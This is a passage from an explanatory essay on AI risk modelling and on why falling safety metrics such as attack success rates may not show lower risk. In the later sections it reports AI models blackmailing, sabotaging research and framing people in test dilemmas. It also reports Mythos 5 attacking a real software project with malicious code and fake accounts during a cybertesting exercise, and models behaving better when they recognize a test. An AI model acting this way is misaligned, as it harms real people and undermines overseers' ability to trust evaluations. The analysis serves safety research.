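| Jailbreaks on copyright requests that succeed against GPT-4 Turbo | 0.6% |
| Share of real requests that use a well-known jailbreak | 0.95% |
| Copyright lawsuits per takedown notice | 0.2% |
| Requests a year | 3.65 million |
| Typical damages award | $31,591 |

Multiplying these factors gives about $13,000 a year. Yu and colleagues round each factor to a power of ten, or to halfway between two powers, and get $10,000. The first four factors imply 0.41 lawsuits a year, so about two years in three would pass without a lawsuit.

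In 202 US cases, the range of awards within two standard deviations of the middle, on a logarithmic scale, was $345 to $2.9 million. Using the low end instead gives a yearly cost of about $140, and using the high end gives about $1.2 million.

Using a typical award also makes the estimate of expected cost too low. Yu and colleagues chose it to avoid an estimate driven by rare, huge awards, but an expected loss depends on the average award, which those huge awards raise. If awards follow a log-normal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with this spread, the average award is about $400,000 and the expected cost is about $165,000 a year.

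The lawsuit rate is probably the weakest factor. It divides lawsuits by takedown notices, but a copyright holder would rarely learn of a passage copied in a private chat, so the true rate per violation is probably far lower. The share of requests that use a jailbreak is also a poor measure, since most jailbreaks have nothing to do with copyright and some people ask for a protected text without using one.

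### Three rough links and one precise one

Measuring one link precisely hardly improves the overall estimate when the other links are this uncertain. Suppose a developer knows that its model gives harmful answers to between 9% and 11% of harmful requests, but its estimates of three other links, such as the number of attempts, each span a tenfold range. The expected harm is 1,000 times as high if all three are at the top of their ranges as it is if they are all at the bottom.

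Independent errors would partly cancel. If each range is a 90% interval and the errors follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the widths combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. A factor of ten has a width of 1 on this scale, and the range from 9% to 11% has a width of 0.09:

combined width = √(1² + 1² + 1² + 0.09²) ≈ 1.73

The 90% interval for expected harm then spans a factor of 10^1.73, or about 54. Measuring the rate of harmful answers perfectly would still leave that factor at about 54. Narrowing one of the rough links from a factor of ten to a factor of two would reduce it to 28. If one person guessed all three rough links and erred in the same direction each time, the interval could span a factor closer to 1,000.

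### From a laboratory result to an outbreak

For catastrophes, researchers have no data on the last links in the chain and have to rely on judgement. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the Forecasting Research Institute in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They asked participants to predict the results of the trial of novices in a laboratory before those results were reported, and to say what different results would imply about the risk of an outbreak.

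Most respondents overestimated how often novices would succeed and how much AI would help them. The actual success rates were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it. Superforecasters came closest, with median forecasts of 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%, although they know the laboratory work best. The groups were small, so some of the difference between them may be due to chance.

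The survey also asked how likely a disease outbreak caused by people, by accident or on purpose, was to kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

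The respondents then considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 5% of novices succeeded without AI and 25% with it. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7%, compared with 0.3% if AI made little difference. A fivefold uplift therefore roughly doubled the estimated risk. If half of the novices succeeded, the median estimate was 1.3%.

Both answers roughly fit a simple assumption that a third of the risk grows in proportion to novices' success and the rest stays the same. Fivefold success would then multiply the risk by 2.3, to 0.7%, and tenfold success would multiply it by 4, to 1.2%. The unchanged part could come from laboratory accidents and trained biologists. However, the answers are medians across many respondents, and perhaps none of them reasoned this way.

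The link between uplift trial results and outbreak risk rests entirely on opinion. It can't be checked for trial-level surrogacy because no uplift trial has a corresponding outbreak rate. Observing whether an outbreak occurs is unlikely to show soon which estimates are right, since 2028 would almost certainly pass without such an outbreak whether the true chance was 0.3% or 0.7%. Forecasters' accuracy in predicting the trial doesn't help much in choosing between their estimates either, because the 15 most accurate gave a median outbreak estimate of 0.18%, which is close to everyone else's given how widely the answers varied. Estimates for the hypothetical trials were much closer together in the second survey, but respondents had by then seen one another's forecasts and could have converged on a wrong answer.

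*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes earlier estimates of how much more likely an epidemic started by a lone terrorist would become if AI enabled an additional 10% of all science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. Anterola and colleagues calculated expected harm for cyberattacks but considered the biological evidence too limited to support a numerical estimate.

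### Arguments for and against risk models

The best argument for these risk models is that people already make the same assumptions without writing them down. A company that releases an AI system because of its low attack success rate is assuming something about how many attackers there are and what they can do with an answer. Stating the assumption as a number allows critics to dispute it. The copyright example is easy to criticize because it lists each factor separately. A risk model can also show which measurement would reduce the uncertainty most. In the calculation with three rough links, it showed that another round of red teaming would have been a waste of money.

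An estimate can seem more precise than it is, because people tend to repeat a figure like $13,000 without its range. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. Broad bands better reflect how little anyone knows, though a band can still be wrong.

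Missing scenarios are harder to fix, since a total includes only the routes to harm that someone thought of. SaferAI's models leave out entirely new kinds of attack. They are also poorly suited to attacks that nobody attempts today, because any multiple of zero attempts is zero. The models also leave out improvements in defence, which makes the estimated losses too high. Experts who think mainly about ordinary attacks may make the estimates too low by neglecting rare disasters.

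Methods from older industries also transfer imperfectly to AI. An engineer can estimate how often a power grid will fail from the failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers. Wisakanto's group points out that a neural network doesn't divide into such parts, and that its behaviour can change with every update. Yu and colleagues discuss Dobbe's broader objection that AI failures arise from complex interactions between technology and people, which probabilities of component failure don't capture. Yu and colleagues reply that nuclear power and aviation have the same problem, and that engineers there use risk models to compare orders of magnitude and then add safety margins. That is a good defence of using a model to decide what to study or fix first, but a much weaker one of approving a release because its estimated total risk is below some limit.

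### Capability thresholds as decision rules

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead of estimating risk. In their safety frameworks, which are published policies for managing severe risks, they typically commit to applying certain safeguards if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. This can be sensible even when nobody can estimate the risk, because if the safeguards are a small burden compared with the possible harm, a developer doesn't need to know whether the chance of disaster is 0.1% or 1% before adding them.

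A threshold can also take effect when tests fail to rule out a danger. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), several developers report that their evaluations no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse. Such a result is a good reason to add safeguards, but it doesn't measure the probability of an attack.

Thresholds are less useful for deciding whether safeguards are enough. SaferAI's researchers object that a company that never estimates risk can't know how much its safeguards reduce it. A framework also has no effect on dangers for which it sets no threshold. Anterola's group found that the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, after an earlier version put off setting one.

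*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. The criteria come from SaferAI's own proposal for how companies should manage risk, so a low score partly reflects disagreement with that proposal. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it, but a court would have trouble deciding whether a company had broken a promise to prevent "severe" harm if the company had never defined the word.

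## When a falling metric does not show lower risk

A fall in a model's attack success rate from 10% to 5% shows lower risk only if the test still measures the same thing and the other steps between the model and the harm haven't become more dangerous.

### One improvement with five outcomes

Each month, users of the hypothetical chatbot from earlier seek harmful help in 1,000 conversations and get 100 usable answers, which are expected to lead to one event costing $200,000. An update then cuts the share of harmful requests that get a usable answer from 10% to 5%. The table shows what happens if nothing else changes and what happens if one other factor also changes.

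| What else changes | Usable answers | Expected events | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 0.5 | $100,000 |
| Conversations triple | 150 | 1.5 | $300,000 |
| Each usable answer is four times as likely to cause an event | 50 | 2 | $400,000 |
| Half of the people seeking harmful help move to an untested model | 175 | 1.75 | $350,000 |
| Only mild answers disappear | 50 | 1 | $200,000 |

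If each conversation becomes half as dangerous but the number of conversations triples, events rise from 1 to 1.5. An individual user is safer, but society suffers 50% more harm. Use only has to double to cancel the improvement. Growth on this scale is realistic. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week and finds that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. The estimates by Mengesha's group for chatbots and self-harm follow the same pattern.

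A more capable model can make each answer more harmful. If a usable answer becomes four times as likely to cause an event, the expected number of events is two a month rather than 0.5. If each event instead becomes four times as severe, the expected number is still 0.5. The expected loss is $400,000 in both cases. Red teaming would miss both changes. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears. They also rarely include a baseline of what a motivated person could do with ordinary tools, so testers don't learn how much harm each answer adds.

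Blocking misuse on one model can move it to another. In the table, 500 of the 1,000 people leave the tested model for an untested one that gives usable answers to 30% of harmful requests. The tested model's rate is still 5%, so it gives 25 usable answers, while the untested model gives 150. The tested model now causes 0.25 events a month, down from 1, but the total for society rises to 1.75. If instead only the 50 people whom the update newly refuses try the untested model, 15 of them get a usable answer there, and the total is 0.65 events a month.

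Models differ enough in their resistance to jailbreaks that someone blocked by one could benefit from switching to another. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found that jailbreaks hardly ever worked on Anthropic's Claude models but succeeded 45% of the time against DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A test of one model can't measure how many people would switch.

In the last row, 90 of the original 100 answers are mild, such as insults, and cause no events. The other 10 together cause one event a month. The update removes 50 of the mild answers, so the rate halves but the expected number of events stays at one. (In the surrogate paradox described earlier, harm rises.) The chance that a usable answer leads to an event has doubled from 1% to 2%, so multiplying the new rate by the old 1% would wrongly suggest that harm had halved. Most safety benchmarks couldn't detect this because they don't distinguish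 between levels of severity.

### The injury rate at Texas City

In 2004, BP's oil refinery in Texas City had few minor accidents. Its rate of recordable injuries was the lowest in its history and about a third of the average for US refineries. On 23 March 2005, an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180.

The injury rate mostly reflects falls, cuts and strains, because those are the most common accidents. The explosion happened because operators overfilled a distillation tower while its instruments gave misleading readings, and flammable liquid escaped through a vent and ignited. Handrails and safety gloves would have lowered the injury rate without making the explosion less likely.

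Suppose a plant has 20 minor injuries a year and a 1 in 50 chance each year of an explosion that kills 15 people. If managers halve the minor injuries without changing the chance of an explosion, the expected number of deaths from explosions stays at 0.3 a year. A year without an explosion is also weak evidence that the risk has fallen, since 49 years in 50 would pass without one anyway.

Managers at the Texas City refinery had more relevant information than the low injury rate. Accidents there had killed 23 people over the previous 30 years, three of them in 2004. The US Chemical Safety Board investigated the explosion and concluded that reliance on the injury rate had hidden how dangerous the refinery's processes were. An AI company that counts every kind of policy violation in one figure could make the same mistake, because the figure would mostly reflect common violations such as rude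 answers, not the much rarer answers that help with a serious attack.

### Goodhart's law and low-tar cigarettes

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the better-known version of Goodhart's law, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. This does not always happen, and it can happen without anyone cheating.

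Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each with a true attack success rate of 10%, and tests each one on 159 requests, the number in HarmBench. If the test errors are independent, the lowest of the 20 measured rates will be about 6% on average. A developer that releases this version and publishes its score will seem to have cut the rate by 40%, although it only picked the version with the luckiest result. On a fresh set of requests, that version's measured rate would return to about 10%.

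People may also improve a metric in ways that do little to improve what it measures. According to US Federal Trade Commission figures, the sales-weighted average tar yield of American cigarettes, as measured by machine, fell from 21.6 milligrams in 1968 to 12 in 1998. Part of this 44% fall came from the filter ventilation described in the first section, which smokers could offset by puffing harder.

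Smokers' risk of dying of lung cancer did not fall as tar yields fell. In two large American Cancer Society studies, male smokers were about 12 times as likely to die of lung cancer as men who had never smoked around 1960, and about 24 times as likely in the 1980s. For women, the ratio rose from about 3 to about 13. Later generations of smokers, especially women, had started younger and smoked for longer, so these figures don't show that low-tar cigarettes were more dangerous. But anyone who judged the risk by tar yields would have expected it to fall.

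If an update halves attackers' chance of success on each try, they can also compensate by trying more often. This may remove most of the update's benefit, as in the earlier calculation of retries.

### Training on cases like the test

A developer can lower a failure rate by training the model on cases like those in the test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how far such an improvement carries over to other situations. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time. The model was pretrained before Anthropic published the original dilemmas, so it could not have learned about them in pretraining.

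The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI behaved well. This reduced the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also included the AI's reasoning about its ethics and values, and then to about 1% when the researchers nearly tripled the amount of training text.

However, separate automated audits for a wider range of misbehaviour found no decrease. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on such dilemmas, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models also differ in other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

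How much a falling metric overstates the drop in risk depends on how much of the risk the test covers. Suppose 5% of difficult situations resemble the test, and a model misbehaves in 22% of those and 22% of the rest. If training cuts the rate to 1% in the situations that resemble the test and changes nothing else, the overall rate falls only to about 21%. When the test covers the whole problem, training on it makes sense, and Kutasov's group recommends doing so for narrow faults such as a weakness to one jailbreak.

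### Models that recognize the test

A failure rate can also fall because models recognize that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues found that such recognition had become more common, but it is harder to show how much of a particular improvement it explains. The UK AI Security Institute tried to find out after one of its own tests went wrong.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network but left it connected to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

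Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this case for the institute with simulated tools and no internet access. They took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16 pieces included. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

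Of the seven models in the replay, only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. But its reasoning also showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test, and models with this awareness generally didn't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this awareness may explain part of the improvement. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models.

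In a separate experiment, the institute ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
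| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did far better, but they also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi's group therefore could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains it.

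Suppose a newer model never attacks when it recognizes the test, and otherwise attacks in 60% of runs, as Mythos 5 did. If it recognized the test in 90% of runs, its attack rate would be 6%. To reach Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3%, it would have to recognize the test in 99.5% of runs. Test awareness could therefore explain most of the fall even if the model sometimes failed to recognize the test, but it could explain all of the fall only if the model almost always recognized it. A model's written reasoning isn't enough to determine how often this happens, because the model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

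GPT-5.5's zero is misleading for another reason. When the model stopped short of an attack, it mainly cited practical obstacles, which a more capable model may overcome, whereas the newer Claude models mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. The rate rose to 7% and then 32% in OpenAI's later models, though the 32% is uncertain because GPT-6 Astra reasoned in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

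### A changed judge, prompt set or tester

A failure rate can also fall because the testers changed how they measure it. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful both before and after an update. The old judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 2% of harmless ones, which gives a measured rate of 10.8%. If the testers switch to a judge that flags 50% of harmful answers and 0.5% of harmless ones, the measured rate falls to about 5.5%. Real judges can differ by more than this, as they did for Claude Haiku in the section on red teaming.

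The formula that turns verdicts into a score matters as well. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model whether records of agents' work are safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

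A developer could reduce the number of dangers its model misses in R-Judge to zero by making the model label every record "unsafe". Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, such a model would have a precision of 0.527, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.69. That F1 is higher than those of five of the 21 models that Wang's group tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The model o3-mini correctly recognized 97% of the safe records, but its F1 was only 0.702 because it missed more of the unsafe ones.

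Changing a test's prompts can also lower the measured rate without making the model safer. If half of the requests succeed 19% of the time and half succeed 1% of the time, the overall rate is 10%. If the next edition draws only a quarter of its requests from the first group, the rate for the same model falls to 5.5%. The wording of requests also matters. Wang and colleagues tested 22 models, and 11 of them refused every forbidden request when it was posed in one way. When they averaged the results over three jailbreak templates, no model had a perfect score.

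An attack success rate may fall because the testers had less time or skill than those who tested the previous version. Low rates have often risen sharply under stronger testing, as *ForesightSafety Bench* found for some models that had almost never failed under plain requests. If a report leaves out the testers' hours, tools and experience, readers can't tell whether the model was more resistant or the attack was weaker.

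### Safety scores that track capability

A model may also do better on a safety test because it is more capable in general. Greater capability can reduce risk, since the model may make fewer careless mistakes, but it can also make the model more useful to an attacker. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave that name to presenting general progress as progress in safety, and tested how many safety benchmarks make this possible.

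Researchers collected scores for 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that best distinguished the models, which they called the capabilities score. It accounted for 71% of the variation in the test scores. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 would mean that the benchmark and the capabilities score put the models in the same order.

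Developers used MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which measure whether people or AI judges prefer a model's answers, as tests of alignment. MT-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.79 with capability, and Chatbot Arena scores had a correlation of 0.62. The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so these two alignment scores behaved much like additional capability tests. Ren and colleagues found high correlations for many other safety benchmarks, while some measures got worse as capability rose. They also warned that a benchmark with a low correlation can still measure nothing useful.

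Later studies have found no single relationship between safety and capability. On R-Judge, Wang's group found that scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had a correlation of 0.76 with F1 but only 0.16 with the share of safe records correctly labeled safe. The second correlation was 0.85 for the first nine models they tested, so a small set of models can be misleading. In fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information, models with more knowledge behaved worse, with a correlation of −0.44.

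The benchmarks also rank the same models differently. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best of 18 scores on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It had the worst score at recognizing safe records in R-Judge. AgentHarm's score doesn't distinguish an agent that refuses from one that tries and fails, so low ability can look like safety. Making such a model more capable could worsen its score without making it more willing to do harm.

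Other recent benchmarks give conflicting results on whether more capable models are safer. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that use a computer for long tasks, found that models better at following instructions were generally safer. It left out runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task, so incompetence is less likely to explain this result. But *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which uses scenarios about human rights, found that newer or larger models in the Claude and Gemini families were much more capable but hardly any safer. Between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, the capability score rose by 0.71 points while the safety score fell by 0.09.

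Ren's group recommends that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. A developer can then compare an improvement with what capability alone would predict. Suppose that among earlier models, failure rates fell by 2 points for every 10-point gain on a capability index. If a new model gains 10 points and its failure rate falls by 5, capability would account for about 2 points of the fall, and better safety training might explain the other 3. The whole fall may be real, but a developer that credits all of it to safety training will overestimate that training's effect.

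### Telling the causes apart

Each of these causes also changes something else that a developer or regulator could measure. The table lists each cause with a check for it, though several causes can operate at once.

| Cause of the fall, or reason harm doesn't follow it | What else would move | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Use is growing | Conversations and attempts at misuse rise | Multiply the rate by the number of attempts |
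| Each answer does more harm | Uplift rises, or jailbroken answers become more accurate | Repeat an uplift trial and grade the answers' accuracy |
| Misuse moves elsewhere | Attempts fall on this model and rise on others | Combine counts from several companies |
| Only mild failures disappear | The remaining failures are more severe on average | Report a separate rate for each level of severity |
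| Attackers compensate | Each person makes more tries | Measure success per person as well as per try |
| The developer picked the luckiest version | The rate rises again on fresh requests | Retest the chosen version on requests kept in reserve |
| The developer trained on similar cases | Failures don't fall on unlike tests | Use a different kind of test that the training team hasn't seen |
| The model recognizes the test | Signs of awareness rise, and failures in real use don't fall | Replay real conversations and measure failures after release |
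| The judge changed | The old version's rate also falls under the new judge | Have both judges and some people grade both versions |
| The prompts changed | The old version's rate also falls on the new prompts | Run both versions on both sets |
| The testers are weaker | They also succeed less often against the old version | Give the same testers equal time with both versions |
| General capability rose | Scores on unrelated tests rise | Compare the fall with what capability predicts |

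Several of the checks require the old version of the model, so a developer should keep it available, along with its answers and the old judge. Regrading stored answers might take an afternoon, while an uplift trial can take more than a year. It makes sense to start with the quickest checks, because the developer doesn't need to explain a fall that disappears when the old judge grades the new answers.

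A fall in the metric is good evidence that a model misbehaves less if the fall is larger than chance would produce, both versions had the same requests, testers and judging, and the fall also appears on a different kind of test or in real use. It shows lower risk only if severe failures also become rarer and the number of attempts multiplied by the harm per failure doesn't grow enough to cancel the gain. If the failure rate halves, for example, that product must stay below twice its earlier value. A developer can check this with a credible upper limit on the growth of both quantities, without exact figures for either. The developer also needs some evidence that misuse hasn't moved to another model.

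Kutasov's group lowered the misbehaviour rate in a way that meets most of the conditions concerning the model's behaviour. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, rather than on dilemmas like those in the test. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations lowered the rate to about 1%, the same level they reached with their largest set of test-like examples, which was about 28 times as large. The model also did better than the others in the experiment on the separate audit's overall measure of misbehaviour.

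The result is convincing because the training was so unlike the test. The model had learned to advise people, but in the test it had to act for itself, so it could not have done well by repeating familiar responses. To check which part of the method mattered, Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. The rate was then 19%, almost as high as before any training. The test and the audit were both Anthropic's own and used artificial situations, so the experiment shows a change in the model's tendencies. Finding out whether that change prevented any harm would require measurements in real use.
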